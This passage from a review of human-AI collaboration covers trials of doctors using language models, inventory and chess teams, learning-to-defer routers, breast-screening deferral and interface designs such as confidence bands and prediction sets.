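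In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused these cases with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The model made its own assessment, then summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Some doctors consulted it from the start and others only after they had answered.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients with rheumatic diseases. Half of the doctors used Prof. Valmed, a language-model product with European clearance for medical use. The trial measured how often the doctor's leading diagnosis was right.

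| Trial | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| ALLIANCE | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

None of the three trials shows complementarity. The first doesn't even clearly show augmentation, since the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The doctors in that trial had access to a system that scored far above them, but it barely helped them.

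The prompts may be part of the explanation, because Goh and colleagues refined the instructions for the AI-alone condition over several attempts, while the doctors used the chatbot however they liked. The 92% also overstates what GPT-4 could have done in a clinic, because a clinician had already interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them up. The figure is still a fair measure of what was available to these doctors on these cases.

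Everett and colleagues designed their system to fix how doctors and the AI interact, and the doctors improved by 7 to 10 points. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI alone still scored highest (87% in the results section, though the abstract gives 90%), but its lead over the doctors who used it could be due to chance. Better design can therefore bring doctors up to about the AI's level.

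The AI's second opinions may also have been less independent than intended. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An AI influenced by the doctor's initial answers is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

ALLIANCE shows why a control group matters. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors' accuracy rose from 22.2% before they consulted the software to 33.3% afterwards, but it rose about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, among doctors who used their ordinary search tools. The software did save time, as its users took 94 seconds per case and the others took 206. It also left its users overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right a third of the time. Three cases are too few to show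 whether the software or the doctors are better at rheumatology in general.

Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI is consistent with this pattern. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also finds automation neglect.

Other trials have found evidence of augmentation, with doctors who had AI help doing better than those who didn't. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which 92 doctors planned the management of five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without and took about two minutes longer per case. In another, 20 clinicians worked through 302 published diagnostic puzzles. When they had help from AMIE, a medical language model, their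 lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 51.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for clinicians who used ordinary search.

At least one medical trial has also met the stricter standard. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, students with a language model beat both unaided students and the model alone. That success didn't carry over to ALLIANCE, a later trial by several of the same researchers that used different cases, different software and qualified doctors.

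*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of doctors using language models and found a small improvement over doctors without them (*g* = 0.20). The 2026 update, with 101 results from 42 studies, found an improvement of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Most of the studies are preprints or simulations. The estimate is fairly believable as an average because it barely changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, but it measures only augmentation, the gain over doctors working without AI.

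This 0.22 isn't comparable with the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found, so the difference doesn't show that AI now helps people less. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many kinds of tasks and participants, and in trials such as Goh and colleagues', the doctors in the control group were not really unaided, because they could look things up.

### Results from working hospitals

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 685 patients in which software highlighted suspicious spots during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

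Neither trial has an AI-alone score for comparison, because the software can't steer the camera. The meta-analysis excluded tasks like this, and augmentation is the right test for them. The extra adenomas were mostly small, though, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

Records from routine use cover far more cases than trials do, but they usually provide less evidence about who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the study, and patient mortality did not change.

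The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so it is unlikely that they were all using it well.

### A team that beat both of its members

The clearest recent success comes from stock control. A shop has to order goods before it knows how many customers will want them, so it risks losing sales if it orders too few and paying for storage if it orders too many. Standard formulas work well when demand is steady and deliveries arrive on time.

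In a classroom experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants each managed the inventory of three products, using real sales records from the clothing chain H&M. Each participant worked under three arrangements, one per product. The score is profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it served every customer and had nothing left over, which nobody can achieve in practice.

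| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula decides | 0.376 |
| A person decides, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| A language model decides, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| A person decides, with advice from the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| The language model decides, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

For each product, Baek and colleagues compared the average score of people working without the language model with that of the model working without people, and kept the better one. These better scores average 0.484. The human-AI team scored 0.534, about 10% higher, and chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. The people working without the language model still had the formula's advice, so the experiment has no score for a wholly unaided person.

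The participants helped by noticing things that the language model missed. Some orders of one product never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as in transit. The language model didn't always catch this, and participants ordered more to compensate. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached, they ordered more than it recommended. This is the same sort of common-sense reasoning that the language model adds to the formula. The participants and the model were about equally good at it, but they missed different things.

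A higher average among people working with an AI doesn't prove that any of them outscored both the AI and their own unaided judgment. Suppose half the participants would score 0.4 alone and half 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average is 0.55. That is higher than the 0.5 that the AI and the average participant score alone, but each participant has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

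Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the team's results with each person's better option. No participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so the researchers had to infer the comparison from the two groups. By this stricter measure, the average gains for the three products were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022. Only the first is clearly different from zero. The average of the three is about 0.02, less than half of the headline gain.

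They also prove a lower limit on the share of people who gained. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of people whose better single option scores $t$ or less, and $F_b(t)$ the share who score $t$ or less with the AI. Then

$$\text{share who gain} \;\ge\; \max_t \,\bigl[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\bigr]$$

If 70% of people would finish at 0.5 or below with their better single option, but only 30% do when working with the AI, at least 40% must gain from working with it. For the three products, Baek and colleagues estimate that the minimum shares who gain are 60%, 30% and 36%.

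The two lower figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The formula uses the threshold where the gap is widest, so chance alone will produce some gap. With about 20 people in each group, an estimate of 10% to 20% would not be unusual even if nobody had gained. The figure for the first product is too large for chance to explain.

The average result is solid, and the average is what matters to a company choosing between arrangements. The result also depended on who made the final decision. When the language model decided and the person offered occasional guidance, the score fell to about the level of people working without the model. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of passing on guidance could narrow or reverse that difference.

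### Chess, where the human contribution faded

Chess has a longer history of such teams, and it suggests that a team's gain can disappear as the machine improves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in the essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The match with computers ended 3–3.

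In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to people, computers and any combination of the two. By Kasparov's account, the teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and Kasparov credits their skill in directing the machines to examine positions deeply. Computers of that period calculated tactics better than any person but could evaluate long-term plans incorrectly, so a person could correct some of their errors.

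It is hard to say exactly when people stopped improving on the play of chess programs. Freestyle tournaments became rare after the first series ended in 2008, and the later ones were not controlled experiments, because entrants used different hardware and software. Meanwhile the programs kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, showed that a neural network could supply much of the positional judgment that people had contributed. Stockfish, the leading free chess program, adopted a neural network in 2020.

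Correspondence chess offers some evidence about the present, since its main international federation allows players to use engines. Players have days to think about each move, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This may be because people can no longer recognise an engine's mistakes, or because engines with that much time rarely make a mistake that loses a game. Either way, a player who overrides the engine risks more than they stand to gain.

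Both explanations concern ability, because a chess player and an engine see the same board. But a shop manager who knows that a road is closed has information that even a stronger model can't work out from its inputs, and that advantage lasts until somebody gives the model that information.

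## Dividing the cases between person and AI

The trials suggest that people are not very good at spotting mistakes in an AI's advice. Deferral removes that task by using a rule, often called a router, to assign each case to the person or the AI in advance. This saves human time, but nobody may ever look at the cases the AI keeps, so the results depend heavily on how well the router assigns cases.

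### The rule for a single case

Let $p_{AI}(x)$ be the chance that the AI is right about case $x$, and $p_H(x)$ the chance that the person is. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of the person's time. Leaving the case to the AI has an expected cost of $L(1-p_{AI}(x))$, and sending it to the person has an expected cost of $L(1-p_H(x)) + c$. The person should therefore decide if

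$$p_H(x) - \frac{c}{L} \;>\; p_{AI}(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when there is no penalty for using the person's time, no router with the same information can make fewer errors than one that uses this comparison.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $500 and a specialist's time costs $20 per case. Asking the specialist is then worthwhile only if they are more than 4 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right.

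| Case | AI right | Person right | Person, less 4 points | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 97% | 95% | 91% | AI |
| Unusual anatomy | 62% | 85% | 81% | Person |
| Blurred scan | 60% | 55% | 51% | AI |
| Faint shadow | 88% | 90% | 86% | AI |

The specialist is slightly better at the faint shadow, but not by enough to justify the $20. The AI keeps the blurred scan even though it will often be wrong, because the specialist would do worse. (A real hospital would probably take the scan again.)

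In practice, a designer has to estimate these probabilities from the same kind of records used to estimate the opportunity and the risk.

### Thresholds and learned rules

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied programs that can decline to answer. The simplest router sends the person every case on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. But a threshold doesn't account for how well the person would do. In the table, any threshold that sends the unusual anatomy to the specialist also sends the blurred scan.

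In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) propose that the router should also learn the person's strengths and weaknesses, an approach they call *learning to defer*. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They also prove that learning about the person adds nothing if the person is equally good at every case.

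One way to do this is to train two models, one to answer the question and one to predict from past decisions whether the person will be right, and then to compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single model that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Its outputs $q$ are positive and add up to 1. For a training case with right answer $y$ and human answer $m$, the training minimises

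$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data, the output for each answer approaches that answer's probability divided by $1+p_H(x)$, and the output for "defer" approaches $p_H(x)/(1+p_H(x))$. For the unusual anatomy, the AI's best answer gets 0.62/1.85 = 0.34 and "defer" gets 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the case goes to the person.

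A model trained this way can concentrate on the cases where the person is weak, which helps most when data are scarce. In one experiment, a simulated person recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint method got 70.1% right, while the two separate models got 62.3%. But the AI may be poor at the cases it has learned to leave to the person, and then it can't stand in when the person is away.

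A later comparison makes learned deferral look less necessary. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, tested seven methods on tasks that included nine with real human answers, among them reading X-rays and identifying hate speech. The plain threshold had the highest accuracy on four of the nine and was never more than 1.4 points behind the best method. The researchers advise starting by comparing the confidence of two separate models, but the plain threshold beat that method on six of the nine tasks. The threshold did clearly worse than their best method (74.7% against 79.5%) with a simulated person who was perfect at half the categories and guessed the others. So it seems sensible to start with a threshold and try something more elaborate if the person's accuracy varies a lot in ways that the AI's confidence doesn't reflect.

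Designers need to check separately how any router affects different groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how often systems flagged harmless tweets as offensive or hateful. For the AI alone, this error rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was 3 points. A router that compared the AI's confidence with the reviewer's widened the gap to 44.9 points.

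### Why nobody can guarantee the best router

Mozannar and colleagues also prove that a good router can be extremely hard to compute. They consider yes-or-no questions where the AI and the router each divide the cases with one straight boundary on a graph of the cases' measurements. Even if some pair of boundaries makes no errors once the person handles their share, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless the problem classes NP and RP are the same, which complexity theorists believe they are not. Without a person to defer to, a perfect straight boundary is easy to find if one exists.

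This is a worst-case result. On artificial data with a perfect solution, two of the seven training methods reached 98% and 99% accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that when a system gives the person a shortlist of answers to choose from, finding the best shortlist is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

In a workplace, the larger difficulty is probably that people's accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built routers that track such changes and tested them on image classification, using simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The routers were 0.9 to 3.5 points more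 accurate than a fixed rule. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline, and feedback on the person's recent answers added little unless the person departed from that pattern. A router that needs such feedback also keeps a running record of each worker's mistakes, which an employer could misuse.

Whether to refer a case to a person also depends on how busy the experts are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can refer questions to a limited pool of experts. The best policy accounts for the delay that each referral causes to everyone behind it in the queue. If an error costs $100 and the model is right 90% of the time at a given confidence, accepting its answer has an expected cost of $10. A $4 expert review is worth it when the queue is empty, but not when the referral would add $7 in delay costs, for a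 total of $11. The confidence below which the model should refer a question therefore changes during the day as the queue grows and shrinks.

In other recent work, the router can choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives guarantees for training such routers, and *MPD²-Router* (2026) applies this to glaucoma, where the router either keeps the AI's answer or picks a particular specialist.

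### Confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones

A threshold works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. An AI that reports 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, yet a router could use its confidence to find every error. A designer can repair calibration by recording how often answers at each confidence level turn out to be right, but this won't help the router if right and wrong answers come with the same confidence.

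In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI is right on 800, and the person is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right. The router sends the person the 200 cases on which the AI is least confident.

| AI errors among the 200 cases | AI would get right | Person gets right | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (confidence tells nothing) | 160 | 140 | 78% |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 84% |
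| 200 (confidence separates perfectly) | 0 | 140 | 94% |

Deferral makes the system worse than the AI alone when confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right, and it reaches the oracle ceiling when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But if the person's and the AI's errors overlap as much as Shi and colleagues found, even a perfect router would reach only 86.5% accuracy.

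In the middle row, the AI is confidently wrong on 100 cases. None of them reaches the person, who could have corrected 70. If the AI were an advisor, the person would see those cases but might well accept the wrong answer.

Confident errors can also persist because, as Saketos and colleagues note, the system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only from the cases it defers to experts. If the AI's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring such cases and never correct its overestimate of the AI's accuracy. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far makes plausible, and keeps deferring until enough expert reviews have come back. It also assumes that the experts are always right, though real experts make mistakes.

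A simpler precaution is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. This finds common failures more easily than rare ones. If the AI settles 10,000 cases and 1% of its answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about two errors on average.

### Sorting scans in medical screening

Breast screening is a natural place to try deferral, because most scans are normal and specialists are scarce. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) presents a router called CoDoC for this kind of work. It needs only the AI's confidence score, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without retraining the product.

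CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better. The designer sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm. The part of the British data used to fit CoDoC had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many different thresholds can fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid choosing among them arbitrarily.

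The researchers then replayed the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
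| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The most convincing result is for CoDoC combined with double reading and set for specificity. It had higher sensitivity and specificity than either double reading or the AI alone, and it cut the clinicians' readings by 66%. Its advantage over double reading was mainly fewer false positives, since the difference in sensitivity amounts to about three cancers. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 20%.

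Other settings involve a trade-off. Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading, with 15% of a single reader's workload. But it would have found about 13 fewer cancers than double reading, according to the table. When set for sensitivity, CoDoC would have found about 32 more cancers than the AI alone and raised about 530 more false alarms. The researchers count specificity as preserved because their test allowed a margin of five percentage points, equivalent to nearly 1,300 women.

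CoDoC also illustrates why separation is needed. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. The researchers show that no router based on the confidence score could have made a significant improvement with the other two.

All these figures come from old records. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation, also based on old records, in which the AI cleared normal mammograms by itself, recalled suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. Replaying old records in this way assumes that clinicians would read just as well if they received only the cases a router picked.

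Programmes that have used AI on live patients have been more cautious. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram, and the trial found more cancers with fewer readings. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists could choose to use an AI that labelled some scans as normal and warned them if they cleared a highly suspicious one. Those who used it found more cancers without recalling more women, but the comparison is less reliable because they chose whether to use it. In both programmes a radiologist looked at every scan and could see the AI's output, so the results combine the effects of sorting cases and advising radiologists. Neither study tested what would happen if the AI cleared women alone.

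Another British study, GEMINI, ran the check in the opposite direction. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how the usual readers decided first, without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked. This adds work, but the AI can't lead the original readers to dismiss a cancer they have seen.

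### When the person chooses what to hand over

A person could also divide the cases, keeping some and delegating the rest to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared delegation in both directions in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using an image-classification task that the AI did better than people. When the AI delegated cases to people, the combination beat the AI alone, even if those people were poor at the task. People did not benefit from delegating cases to the AI.

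The participants misjudged which images they would get wrong. Distrust of the AI doesn't explain the difference, since they followed a sensible strategy and seemed to appreciate the help. To delegate well, people have to know their own weak spots, and the errors that matter most are the ones that feel like correct answers. Specialists may know their limits better than participants classifying everyday images do, so the result may not fully apply to professional work.

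Training people to recognize when to rely on the AI might help. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) explores doing this with selected examples, and proves that a general version of the problem of choosing the best examples is also NP-hard.

It still makes sense to let people take cases back from the AI, because the router can't account for Meehl's broken legs either. Mou and colleagues likewise say that experts should be able to override the AI on cases the router assigns to it.

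### Answering separately, with a second person to break ties

Campagner and colleagues note that deferral uses only one party's judgement on each case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a *hybrid confirmation tree*, which uses both parties' judgements. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This combines hybridisation with a form of deferral in which disagreement, instead of low confidence, triggers the extra review.

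They recombined more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and fake reviews. The tree was more accurate than people with an AI advisor in all ten datasets. Its advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall.

People who had an advisor mostly kept their own first answer when the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and resisted it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, which favors the tiebreakers. At these rates, tiebreakers would settle about 210 disagreements correctly per 1,000 cases, and advised people about 175.

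Following the AI at every disagreement would also have settled about 210 correctly, so the tree seems roughly to match the AI alone when averaged over the ten datasets. It beats the AI in some datasets and only narrows the gap in others. The comparison with advice is also somewhat uneven, because the tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Two people who both had the AI's advice might have done better than one.

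Berger and colleagues give a formula for the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. If each person is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, it is

$$ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a$$

With the 70% person and the 80% AI from before, this gives 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone. Rearranging the formula shows that the tree beats the AI only when

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

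When people are right 70% of the time, the tree stops beating the AI alone once the AI is more than about 84.5% accurate. When people are right 90% of the time, that limit is about 98.8%. The real limits are lower because people tend to make the same mistakes. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula predicts that the tree would score about 70%, so deferring to the AI would have been far better.

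Where people have enough skill, the tree makes good use of scarce experts. Berger and colleagues found that the weakest third of people gained 17 points over AI advice when their tiebreaker came from the strongest third. A hospital could let junior doctors answer first and call on a senior one only when they and the AI disagree. The tree also ensures that at least one person independently reached each final answer, which matters if someone has to be accountable for it.

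### Choosing an arrangement, and the work it leaves

Deferral suits large numbers of similar cases where the AI's confidence identifies most of its errors and the true outcomes eventually become known. The confirmation tree doesn't need past data to fit a router, but it needs one person for every case and sometimes two. An AI advisor is the easiest to install and needs one person per case, but that person has to tell good advice from bad. If the AI is much more accurate than the people and its confidence doesn't reveal its errors, none of the three designs is likely to beat the AI alone.

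Deferral also changes the person's job by removing the easy cases, so reading time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of cases. Suppose that 660 of 1,000 scans take half a minute each and the other 340 take two minutes. Removing the 660 quick scans cuts the number of scans by 66%, but cuts reading time by only 33%, from 1,010 minutes to 680. Measuring time directly is therefore better, as the GEMINI researchers did when they timed their extra reviews with a stopwatch.

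Reading only difficult scans all day may also be more tiring, and people who no longer see ordinary cases can lose practice. No person can vouch for a scan that only the AI has read, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks of sharing decisions this way.

These changes can make the router assign cases less well. The router relies on an estimate of $p_H(x)$ that usually dates from when the person read every case, got some rest during the easy ones and knew that most scans were normal. If the person's accuracy on hard cases falls once they see only those, the router will keep sending them cases that the AI would now handle better. A designer should therefore measure the person's accuracy again after the router has been in use for a while.

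## What to show the person, and when

When an AI only advises, the person has to judge the advice, but the designer can choose whether and when to show it and what it contains. Most of these choices reduce one kind of mistake and make the opposite kind more common.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. If they answer first, they have at least examined the case and will notice if the AI disagrees.

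Asking for an answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in an online experiment where 199 people had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some had to wait for it. Others saw the suggestion immediately in one of two ordinary explanatory displays.

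The forcing steps reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary displays, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. This is a problem because people who don't enjoy it are more likely to over-rely, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

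Having people make their own estimate before they see advice doesn't fully protect them from bad advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would reoffend or fail to appear in court. Participants made an estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases their first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases they made it worse after seeing the advice.

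Under-reliance is the more common failure, because people become attached to their first answer, as they did in Berger and colleagues' datasets. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study also did slightly better when they saw the AI's assessment from the start. So answering first does not dependably raise accuracy, but it does record what the person thought before the AI influenced them.

### Recommendations, confidence figures and explanations

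A bare recommendation doesn't help the person decide whether to trust it. A confidence figure can help if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. An explanation is supposed to help by letting the person check the AI's reasoning.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations made no detectable difference on average.

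An explanation that only persuades can still look useful in a trial. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right on 240 and only the person is right on 140. Suppose an explanation makes the person accept the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often in both groups. It prevents 24 harmful overrides and 14 useful ones, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. But the person is no better at spotting the AI's errors, and more persuasion of this kind can never take the pair past the AI's own accuracy. If a trial compares people with and without explanations but doesn't also test the AI on its own, readers could easily mistake this gain for better judgement.

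Explanations can also make an AI less persuasive. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) study a theoretical model in which a person and an AI disagree either because the AI used a fact the person missed or because they interpreted the same facts differently. The person defers more readily in the first case. If the AI gives no reasons, the person may assume that it used a fact they missed, so making the AI harder to interpret can make it more persuasive. That would improve decisions if the AI is usually right when the two disagree, but the person would have no way to recognise when it is wrong.

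Language models can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users confuse polished writing with reliability, and that trustworthy confidence figures are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

Even an accurate confidence figure may work badly if people consistently give it too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing the full range of scores with a few bands whose boundaries are chosen to offset people's biases. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whose risk is above 50%, and the doctor averages the AI's estimate with their own. If the AI's estimate is 70% and the doctor's is 20%, the average is 45% and the doctor doesn't treat. If the display instead shows only "above 50%", and the doctor knows that patients in this band have an average risk of 85%, the doctor's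 average becomes 52.5%, which is enough to treat.

The display isn't deceptive, because the band's average is true. But the doctor may have had a good reason for the low estimate, such as a test result the AI didn't have, and showing the band overrides that reason too. Bands therefore suit people who undervalue the AI's advice and have little information of their own.

### Evidence without a verdict

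Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposes dropping the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that a recommendation narrows the person's task to accepting or rejecting one answer. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the person chooses which possibilities to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each. A doctor looking at a mole could ask for the evidence for and against melanoma, then do the same for the possibility that the mole is harmless.

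In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation. But they also rejected good advice slightly more often. A similar display for fact checkers, which showed the evidence but no verdict, also reduced over-reliance.

The design is more work for users, who have to weigh the evidence themselves. A novice may not know which possibilities to ask about, or may just count the points on each side. The evidence also usually comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so if the model misreads the image, the evidence may be wrong too.

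### A shortlist of answers

With many possible answers, an AI can rule out most of them and leave the person to choose among the rest. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, produces a *prediction set*, a shortlist with a stated chance of containing the right answer:

1. Take past cases with known answers that the AI did not train on, and record the probability it gave to the right answer in each.
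2. Find a threshold that this probability reached in 95% of the cases (or slightly more, to allow for a limited sample).
3. For a new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the threshold.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. Harder cases tend to get longer lists. The 95% is an average over all cases, though, so the lists could be much less reliable for an unusual group of patients.

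If the person has to choose from the list, their accuracy is

$$\Pr(\text{list contains the right answer}) \times \Pr(\text{person picks it, if it is there})$$

Suppose a list of possible answers is 95% reliable, meaning that it includes the right answer 95% of the time, and people pick the right answer 85% of the time when it is listed. They will be right in about 81% of cases. A shorter list that is 90% reliable might raise the 85% to 93%, making them right in about 84% of cases. But a list with only one answer leaves people nothing to do but approve it. The best reliability therefore depends on how people choose, and it may not be a conventional figure such as 95%.

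Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 participants classify images with the help of an AI's list of possible answers. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose an answer outside it. This may not carry over to a hospital, where a doctor can know facts that the AI doesn't. If those facts point to the correct diagnosis but it isn't on the list, a doctor who must choose from the list is certain to be wrong.

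The most likely answers also don't always make the best list. Suppose the AI gives disease A a 45% probability, B 35% and C 20%. The doctor can't tell A from B, but can always tell C from either.

| List | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 45% |
| A and B | 40% |
| A, B and C | 60% |
| A and C | 65% |

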